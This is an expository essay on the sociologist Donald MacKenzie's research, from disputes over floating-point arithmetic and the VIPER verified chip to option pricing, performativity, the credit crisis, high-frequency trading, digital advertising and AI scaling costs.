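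The main dispute was over very small numbers. In the proposed format, the smallest ordinary positive number was 2⁻¹²⁶. The computer maker DEC rounded anything smaller down to zero. William Kahan, a Berkeley mathematician who advised the chip maker Intel, wanted to fill the gap with extra, less precise numbers. If X is 2⁻¹²⁶ and Y is one and a half times as large, then Y − X is 2⁻¹²⁷. DEC's method turns this into zero, so (Y − X) + X gives X instead of the correct answer, Y, which Kahan's method gives. But DEC's supporters could show that Kahan's extra numbers caused large errors in some multiplications, and his method was also harder to build into a machine.

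Kahan won. Most of the active committee members came from the San Francisco area, as did Intel, and nearly all the meetings took place there. MacKenzie claimed only tentative evidence that company interests had affected the result. He argued more firmly that everyone's agreement on ordinary arithmetic could not settle which approximation of it the committee should choose.

### The VIPER affair

In 1986 an advisory council to the British government suggested that the government eventually require mathematical proof for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. Such a proof, called formal verification, shows that a system's design meets its specification, and a computer usually checks the steps. Three researchers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory, led by John Cullyer, were already working on VIPER, a microprocessor simple enough to verify this way.

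They couldn't get from the specification to the circuit in one step, so they planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions of the chip. Level A set out what each instruction should do. Level B added the steps in carrying it out, level C showed the chip's main components, and level D gave the individual logic gates in enough detail to manufacture the chip.

At the end of 1986 the team wrote that it had used formal methods to prove that gate-level designs matched the specification, but it made clear in the same paper that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. Even so, two electronics firms agreed to make prototype chips, and a small company called Charter Technologies took on the software and development tools. The technical press said that VIPER came with a mathematical proof that it had no design faults.

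Meanwhile Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, was redoing the upper part of the chain by machine. Cullyer had linked levels A and B with pencil and paper in three weeks. Cohn's version spelled out each logical inference, more than a million in all, and took six person-months. She then tried to link the specification to level C, but gave up in May 1988, after more than seven million steps, because finishing would have taken a lot of work and been of little research interest. By then she was also worried about how people were advertising the chip.

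NASA asked a Texas firm, Computational Logic, to assess the proof. Its reviewers, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, accepted only Cohn's link between A and B as formal. The British team had connected C to D by simulation and case-by-case checking, and Brock and Hunt saw no proof that it had covered every case. They described the chip as "intensively simulated and informally checked". (Computational Logic was developing a proved microprocessor of its own, but Cullyer seems to have accepted the criticisms, since he wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of a draft.)

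VIPER was selling badly in any case, because it was too slow and simple for many uses. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging among other things that it had misrepresented the chip by calling it proved. The ministry disputed this. Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge had to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. Nobody had found a mistake in the chip itself. MacKenzie described the dispute in *The fangs of the VIPER*, published in *Nature* in August 1991.

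In 1987 MacKenzie, Eloína Peláez and James Fleck wrote that it might not be long before a "court of law has to decide what constitutes a mathematical proof procedure". Mathematicians had accepted different kinds of argument at different times, and the three expected such differences to surface once money and safety rules depended on proofs. The prediction was good but only half true, since there was a lawsuit but no ruling. MacKenzie later overstated their confidence, writing that they had predicted a ruling would "inevitably" follow.

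His second prediction was that people would go to court over the rules of logic themselves. Many proof programs assume, for example, that either a statement or its negation must be true, and some mathematicians refuse to assume this in certain cases. This prediction seems less likely than the first. He knew of no computer proof that anyone had rejected on such grounds, and VIPER's critics complained about missing steps in the proof, not about its logic.

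### What counts as a proof

MacKenzie developed this research into *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), which won him a second Merton Award in 2003. According to a review in American Scientist, a central question of the book is whether proof is an exercise in formal logic or a social process by which people come to agree on what is true. MacKenzie, his colleagues and his students interviewed dozens of people for the book, and the reviewer thought he let both sides state their case.

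In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) had already distinguished two meanings of "proof". Logicians favour formal proof, a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanical rule. A machine can check such a proof without understanding it. Mathematicians favour rigorous argument, which is what they normally publish. It skips steps that an expert can fill in and counts as a proof because other experts find it convincing.

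After the VIPER case, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, pointed out that if only formal proofs count, most of mathematics is unproved. Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, had used the same fact in 1979 to attack program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues discuss it, reuse it and connect it to other results, and that nobody would ever do that with thousands of lines of formulas about a program. Edsger Dijkstra, a leader of the movement to make programming mathematical, called their paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". But he too found long formal proofs unconvincing, and wanted short ones that a person could understand.

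Mathematicians had a similar argument over the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of cases and having a computer check them. Many mathematicians felt uneasy about a proof they could not check by hand. Appel and Haken replied that a person is more likely than a machine to make a mistake in such a long calculation. As in the VIPER dispute, people disagreed about whom or what to trust even when they agreed about the logic.

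Cohn emphasised that formal proof also leaves two gaps. No proof can show that the specification matches what its designers wanted, and because the proof is about a description of the chip, the chip itself may still have a flaw. People also have to trust the proof checker, which is itself a program. Cohn's system, HOL, reduces this problem because only a small core program can approve each step, so people need to trust that core and the computer it runs on, but not everything built on top of it.

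In his 2018 interview with Schyfter, MacKenzie described this research as having academic interest "if not much wider public interest". He had more fun with subjects like missiles and finance, partly because people at parties didn't glaze over when he described them.

The Lean and Mathlib communities have since used machine checking to certify a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries.

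### Neural networks and supercomputers

MacKenzie's connection with AI predates his recent essays. He was one of three supervisors of Mikel Olazaran, whose 1991 Edinburgh thesis was a historical sociology of research on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Neural networks became the dominant approach in AI two decades later, and they are the systems behind today's chatbots.

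MacKenzie was also studying the fastest computers of the time. *The Seymour Cray Era of Supercomputers* (2025), which he wrote with Boelie Elzen, returns to a subject they had published on together since 1991. Cray was an American engineer with an almost legendary reputation. In Martin's summary of their early explanation, Cray's charisma depended on a network he had built around one kind of machine and a small number of sales to familiar customers. Some of those customers designed nuclear weapons, so MacKenzie also looked for the influence of the American weapons laboratories on supercomputers. He found little beyond the emphasis on fast floating-point arithmetic. Martin thought this missed the main point, which was how much the military used computers to design, build and operate weapons.

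### The logarithm in AI's growth

MacKenzie has written two essays on AI for the *London Review of Books*. In "The Future of Search" (November 2025), he wrote about why the parallel programming of Nvidia's chips matters to AI. Training a neural network involves multiplying large grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids requires a billion multiplications of individual numbers, which is slow if they are done one at a time. But no entry in the answer depends on any other, so a chip that does many calculations at once is much faster. Nvidia had developed such chips mainly for video games.

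In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie (2026) asks why AI companies are so determined to build bigger systems. Part of his answer is the lesson they drew from the history of neural networks. Early networks often worked worse than rival methods, and their supporters thought the algorithms were wrong. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, running on two Nvidia chips in a student's bedroom, won a major image-recognition contest, making 40 per cent fewer errors than its best conventional rival. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its creators, concluded that the trouble had mainly been "a question of scale". Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the company's early faith in scale as almost religious. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models got steadily better at predicting the next word as the models, their data and the computing power grew.

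MacKenzie takes these "scaling laws" seriously, but notes that they are generalisations from experience and could break down. He is worried by the word "log" in a 2025 blog post by Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input is multiplied by the same number. If a tenfold increase in spending buys one point of improvement, that point costs an extra $90 million when spending starts at $10 million, and an extra $9 billion when it starts at $1 billion.

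The public shares the cost through the electricity system. A gas-fired power station being built in Pennsylvania to help meet demand from data centres will generate 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than all of Scotland uses at its winter peak. MacKenzie suggests two reasons why companies carry on despite the cost. They may expect the best model to take most of the market, even if its lead is small, or they may hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to something like superintelligence. He sees a clear risk that investors will lose much of their money, but doesn't claim to know whether AI is a bubble.

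Progress can stay steady even with diminishing returns on spending. MacKenzie cites researchers at Epoch AI who calculate that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. As long as that continues, the logarithm of that computation rises by about the same amount every year. Under Altman's formula, progress would slow only if growth in computation slowed, for lack of money, power or chips.

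*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It found that the length of the tasks AI models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. This doesn't contradict MacKenzie, because METR plots task length against the date, while Altman's formula relates an "intelligence" that has no units to the resources spent. Task length can also rise sharply when a model improves only a little. Suppose a task fails if any one step goes wrong, and each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The model then has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and halving the error rate raises that to 138. So successive gains may become both more expensive and more useful, and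 neither curve alone can show whether the spending is worth it.

AI developers may run out of training data before they run out of money. Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's creators, argues that they have nearly exhausted the text on the internet. An unnamed specialist told MacKenzie that AI systems might start to produce useful new training data themselves, and that this would lead to superintelligence: "We're very close." MacKenzie follows this with a warning from Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language models for Maltese. Much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation, and a model trained on all the Maltese text online is much worse than one trained on carefully chosen text.

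MacKenzie's University of Edinburgh page describes his research on foundation models and the AI agents built on them as just beginning. His publication list, which he updated in April 2026, includes no later essay on AI and no title about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. "AI's Scale" does not discuss alignment either.

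## Financial markets and online advertising

By 1999 MacKenzie was interviewing economists and traders about the possibility that people had made a piece of mathematics more accurate by using it.

### Pricing an option

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price, the strike price, on or before a set date. A put option gives the right to sell. If a call on a share has a strike price of 100 and the share is at 120 when the option expires, the call is worth 20. If the share is at 90, the call is worthless and the holder loses what they paid for it. Merchants were trading options on Dutch East India Company shares in Amsterdam by 1688. Governments often regarded options as gambling, and Britain banned them in 1734, though traders widely ignored the ban.

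The value of a call seems to depend on how fast people expect the share to rise. Around 1970 the American economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton showed that, on certain assumptions, it doesn't. For a share that pays no dividend, and a call that can be used only on its final day, their formula is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T]/(σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

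Users enter the share price S, the strike price K, the time left in years T, the riskless interest rate r and the volatility σ, which measures how much the share price fluctuates. N here is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. If the share price and strike price are both 100, with a year left, volatility of 20 per cent and an interest rate of zero, N(d₁) is about 0.54, N(d₂) is about 0.46 and the call is worth 7.97.

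The reasoning behind the formula is easier to follow from the position of someone selling this call. The seller can buy 0.54 of a share for 53.98, borrowing 46.02 and using 7.97 of their own money. When the share price changes slightly, this package gains or loses as much as the call. The right fraction of a share changes with the price, so the seller has to keep buying after rises and selling after falls. If the seller could adjust continuously and without trading costs, the package would end up worth exactly as much as the call. The two must therefore cost the same at the start. Otherwise, someone could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one for a riskless profit, which traders call arbitrage.

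In *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003), MacKenzie describes how much tinkering went into this. Black had an equation that he couldn't solve. He and Scholes took an older formula that Case Sprenkle had developed as a graduate student, replaced the share's expected return with the riskless interest rate, and found that the result, suitably discounted, solved the equation. Edward Thorp, a mathematician who traded options, had already guessed at much the same substitution. But he regularly earned far more than the riskless rate from hedged positions, so he had little reason to build a theory on the premise that nobody could. Black and Scholes were readier to assume that markets would eliminate such profits. Merton then reached their equation by the arbitrage argument above, because he distrusted the model of share returns they had started from.

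### The formula in Chicago

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, opened on 26 April 1973, the year Black and Scholes published their option-pricing model. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* (2018), Gladstein found that market prices were 30 to 40 per cent above the theoretical ones and rang Scholes to say "Your model is a joke". When Scholes checked and said the model was right, Gladstein ran down the hall to ask for more money to sell overpriced options.

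The formula alone could not show that Scholes was right, because nobody can observe volatility directly. In the example above, a market price 35 per cent too high would be 10.76, which is also the correct price if volatility is about 27 per cent instead of 20. Traders soon learned to run the formula backwards, calculating an option's "implied volatility" from its price, and to talk of buying and selling volatility.

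Economists could also use implied volatility to test Black's model more strictly. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on it that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices and explained how to find pairs of options whose implied volatilities differed, then buy the one with the lower volatility and sell the other. This trading pushes the two volatilities together, so Black's customers may have been helping his model pass the test.

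MacKenzie reports that by the second half of the 1970s, the gaps between Chicago prices and the model had become too small to matter economically. The fit was never exact, partly because an option's price is hard to pin down. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie 2006) gives an example from Mark Rubinstein, who carried out the most thorough early tests. While Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50, the same option on them traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Rubinstein used averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when trading was often most frantic.

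Markets also came to resemble the model's assumptions, which had been very unrealistic in 1973. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading cost nothing, that people could borrow the whole price of a share at the riskless rate, and that they could freely sell borrowed shares. At the time, commissions were high, and the Federal Reserve's Regulation T forbade investors to buy shares entirely on credit. Commissions later fell, for many reasons. But regulators also let the exchange's professional dealers hedge entirely with borrowed money, as long as their holdings were close to the fraction of a share that the theory prescribed. This is MacKenzie's clearest case of people using the model to make one of its own assumptions true, because the change can be traced to a specific rule.

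The theory also helped make options respectable. One regulator had compared them to "marijuana and thalidomide". The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told MacKenzie that talk of gambling faded once people could speak of efficient pricing.

MacKenzie wrote *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) with Yuval Millo, who was studying the regulation of the exchange. They argued that option theory succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it had discovered existing price patterns.

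### Engines and cameras

*An Engine, Not a Camera* extends the argument to modern finance theory as a whole. It won a book prize from the British International Studies Association's political economy group in 2007 and the American Sociological Association's Zelizer Award in 2008. The title comes from Milton Friedman, who defended unrealistic assumptions by calling economic theory an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it. MacKenzie meant that the engine also changes the world. He took the idea from the French sociologist Michel Callon, who had borrowed the word "performative" from the philosopher J.L. Austin. Austin used it for utterances that perform an action, such as "I apologise".

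"Performativity" has a wide range of meanings, so MacKenzie distinguished several kinds. Generic performativity requires only that people outside universities use a piece of economics. In effective performativity, their use of it affects what happens. In the strongest form, Barnesian performativity, using a model makes the economy more like the model. He named it after Barry Barnes, his PhD supervisor, who had written about beliefs that validate themselves. For example, a banknote is money because we all treat it as money. The opposite is counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the economy less like it.

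MacKenzie did not simply call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because that phrase suggests a false belief that comes true because people hold it, whereas a model can affect people who have never heard of it, through software or a rulebook. He also denied that just any formula could have become true through use. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, people who bought options at those prices would have kept losing money, and others would have made easy arbitrage profits, until traders stopped using the formula.

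This is a sensible concession, but it leaves less for performativity to explain. The formula was able to spread and reshape the market partly because it was already fairly good.

### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 per cent, its worst day ever. The main index future in Chicago, a contract to buy or sell the value of a share index at a later date, fell 29 per cent. Under the model's assumptions about share prices, the probability of a fall that size was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

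The model may have contributed to the crash. Big investors had been buying "portfolio insurance", which the economist Hayne Leland had devised in 1976. They used the theory to guide their trading so as to imitate the effect of owning put options, which were expensive to buy. Suppose an investor wants the equivalent of a million of the shares in the earlier example, each protected by a put at 100. Under the theory, the investor should hold about 540,000 shares and keep the rest in cash. If the price drops at once to 90, the right holding is about 335,000, so the investor has to sell some 205,000 shares into a falling market. When many investors do this together, their selling drives the price down further, and they have to sell again. On the day of the crash, the trader at Leland's firm said that making all the required sales would send prices to zero.

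MacKenzie and Bamford call this counterperformativity because, in the model, prices follow a random walk in which such crashes practically never happen. They add that nobody knows how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash.

The model's fit never recovered after the crash. Options on the same asset with different strike prices have since implied different volatilities, a pattern called the volatility skew. In *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994), Rubinstein called the formula increasingly unreliable in the markets where it should work best. MacKenzie thinks the skew is too large to be only a correction for the risk of another crash. He tentatively suggests that traders, many of whom had nearly been bankrupted by the crash, were also protecting the market as a whole.

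### Might prices have converged anyway?

One objection is that the formula was the right way to price options and traders gradually learned it. MacKenzie replies that the right formula would not have stopped fitting prices in 1987. His reply shows that the formula is not correct always and everywhere, but it might have been roughly correct for the calmer markets of 1976 to 1987, and traders could have learned it then.

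Another rival explanation is the exchange itself. Before 1973, brokers sold options privately, often to amateurs who had no easy way to compare prices. On the exchange, professionals competed to buy and sell standard contracts, and this competition would probably have brought prices down without any theory. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, argues that traders were already valuing and hedging options, and that the model refined what they did. He credits the growth in trading directly to the exchanges and gives the model a "key supporting role".

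The historians of economics Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah doubt the whole approach. They think telecommunications companies' interests explain the results of the US government's radio spectrum auctions much better than game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, although economists often cite the auctions as a triumph of the theory. In his 2006 book, MacKenzie accepts that economics may be an empty gloss on what would have happened without it. He also published their critique of Callon in *Do Economists Make Markets?* (2007), a collection he co-edited.

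MacKenzie's answer is to compare markets with and without the theory as well as the evidence allows, and to accept that the result will not be certain. By 2018 he and Bamford were saying that nobody can separate the model's effect on the level of prices from the effect of the exchange's opening. They relied more on the narrowing of the gaps between implied volatilities, which Black's customers had specific instructions to exploit, but they called even the model's effect on these gaps a hypothesis. This more cautious position seems right, because there is good evidence that the theory changed how traders talked, hedged and dealt with regulators, but only suggestive evidence that it moved prices. In 2025 MacKenzie co-wrote "The Modes of Performativity", a review of the theories that scholars have since built on the idea, with Sevde Nur Unal, Simone Polillo and Koray Caliskan.

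### The credit crisis

A model can also fail because people learn how to exploit it. Before 2008, rating agencies published the software they used to grade securities built from mortgages and other debts. Banks could search for the package that paid the most interest and still earned a high grade, which was almost certain to be the riskiest. MacKenzie and Bamford report that securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, defaulted at around a hundred times the rates one agency had assumed in 2006. They argue that the agency's assumptions were defensible on past experience until people used them to build securities that past experience did not cover.

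MacKenzie's "The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge" (2011), which draws on 87 interviews, examines how specialists missed the risks in securities built from mortgages. A mortgage-backed security pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers, with the lowest layer taking the first losses. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, does the same with other debts, originally those of companies. Although the two are built alike, separate groups of people valued them by different methods, even inside a single rating agency. Then banks began making CDOs out of the lower layers of mortgage-backed securities. One group graded the mortgage-backed securities, and the other used those grades as the starting point for grading the CDOs. Neither had the job of examining the whole chain from house to CDO. Banks could buy poorly rated layers cheaply, repackage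 them and sell most of the result with top ratings. The CDOs displaced the wary investors who had previously bought the lower layers and examined the loans closely, and banks bore much of the eventual loss.

In 2012 the American Sociological Association gave MacKenzie its Granovetter Award for an article, but it is not quite clear which one. His CV gives the number of a 2012 paper on credit derivatives, but the award was for work from the previous two years, which better fits the 2011 study two places earlier in the list. The same numbering error may affect the Kapp Prize of 2003 and the Zelizer Award of 2005, which the CV assigns to *An Equation and its Worlds*. The paper with Millo is two places above it.

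Some people in finance use a model because they hope to prevent what it describes, a practice MacKenzie and Bamford call deliberate counterperformativity. In Chicago, MacKenzie was surprised to find the Options Clearing Corporation using distributions championed by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, in which extreme price changes are far more common than under the normal distribution. Mainstream economists had abandoned these distributions decades earlier because they made the usual statistical methods unworkable. The corporation, which stands between the buyer and seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, used them to calculate how much money trading firms must deposit against losses. Assuming that extreme price changes are more common leads to larger deposits, which make it less likely that one firm's collapse will bring down the rest.

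### Trading at the speed of light

In *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021), MacKenzie turned from studying models to studying cables, radio towers and computer chips. High-frequency trading (HFT) firms use computers that react to price changes within millionths or billionths of a second. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so firms pay to put their machines in the same building as the exchange's, and exchanges may coil up spare cable so that no firm gains by having a nearer rack.

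Distance matters even more between cities. The main American share-index future trades in a data centre outside Chicago, while the shares themselves trade mostly in data centres in New Jersey, some 1,200 kilometres away. Futures prices tend to move first, so a firm that learns of a rise in Chicago before its rivals do can buy shares in New Jersey at out-of-date prices. Light would take about 4 thousandths of a second to cover the distance through air, and about 6 through a perfectly straight glass-fibre cable. Using trading records, Gregory Laughlin, Anthony Aguirre and Joseph Grundfest found that the one-way delay fell by about 3 thousandths of a second between April 2010 and August 2012, first because of a straighter cable and then because firms built chains of microwave towers. Rain can interrupt the microwaves and so affect which firms make money.

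The economist Eric Budish and his colleagues Peter Cramton and John Shim think this race results from a flaw in the rules, which is that exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news breaks, a firm that has posted prices rushes to cancel them while many others rush to trade at them, and whoever is first wins, however small the lead. They found that the typical opportunity to profit from a price mismatch between the Chicago future and a New York fund tracking the same index lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit on each hardly changed despite the competition.

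They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm that was a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another would then have an advantage only when news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the matching, or one time in a thousand. Otherwise the two firms would have to compete on price.

MacKenzie has some sympathy with this kind of reform, but his history suggests that good design will not be enough. Exchanges sell fast connections and data, and firms that have paid for speed want it to remain an advantage. He and his colleagues found that high-frequency trading took over share trading much more completely than government bond trading, where big dealers kept more control over how their customers trade. In his account, a market's rules for matching orders depend a good deal on who can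 set them.

MacKenzie's da Vinci Medal address, published in 2024, was about what he calls "material political economy". Political economists have always asked who makes money and who has power. MacKenzie adds that both can depend on physical and technical details that most people would find too dull to discuss, such as the route of a cable or the order in which a computer handles messages. These details are political because someone could have arranged them differently, and different people would have gained.

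### One advertising slot

*Inside Digital Advertising* (2025), which MacKenzie wrote with the sociologist Koray Caliskan, takes this approach to the advertisements that pay for much of the web. Computers also run auctions in a fraction of a second in this market, but they sell a chance to catch one person's attention.

When someone opens a news site, code in the page requests bids for an empty slot from several advertising exchanges before the article has finished loading. The request describes the page, the device and the rough location, and often includes an identifier, such as a cookie, that lets advertisers recognise the visitor. Each exchange passes the request to firms that bid on behalf of advertisers. Their systems have perhaps a tenth of a second to estimate who the visitor is likely to be and what showing them an advertisement is worth. The exchanges send back their best bids, and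 the publisher's ad server, a program that decides what goes in each slot, compares them with any advertisements the site has sold directly. The winning advertisement then appears, though the reader may already have scrolled past if the bids took too long.

Publishers adopted this system, called header bidding, to get around an older one. Their ad servers used to offer a slot to one exchange after another, starting with whichever had paid best on average. An exchange could win with a $2 bid before the slot was offered to another exchange that had a $5 bidder for that reader. Most large publishers used Google's ad server, which gave Google's own exchange a privileged place in the queue. Header bidding made the exchanges compete at the same time, but Google's ad server still usually made the final comparison. In April 2025 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised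 the markets for publishers' ad servers and advertising exchanges.

MacKenzie and Caliskan argue that platforms get their power from controlling technical arrangements like these, which everyone else has to rely on. With Addie McGowan, they have since called Google's advertising business a "superplatform" because it brings together several platforms that serve different sides of the trade. Such a company can change its competitors' income by changing a default setting or a time limit, without having to forbid anything.

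In 2021, Apple began to make iPhone apps ask users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. Apple, which sells advertising itself, wrote the question. Many people refused. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put the cost to its 2022 revenue at about $10 billion. The change was good for privacy, but it also showed that one company could cost another billions of dollars by adding a simple prompt.
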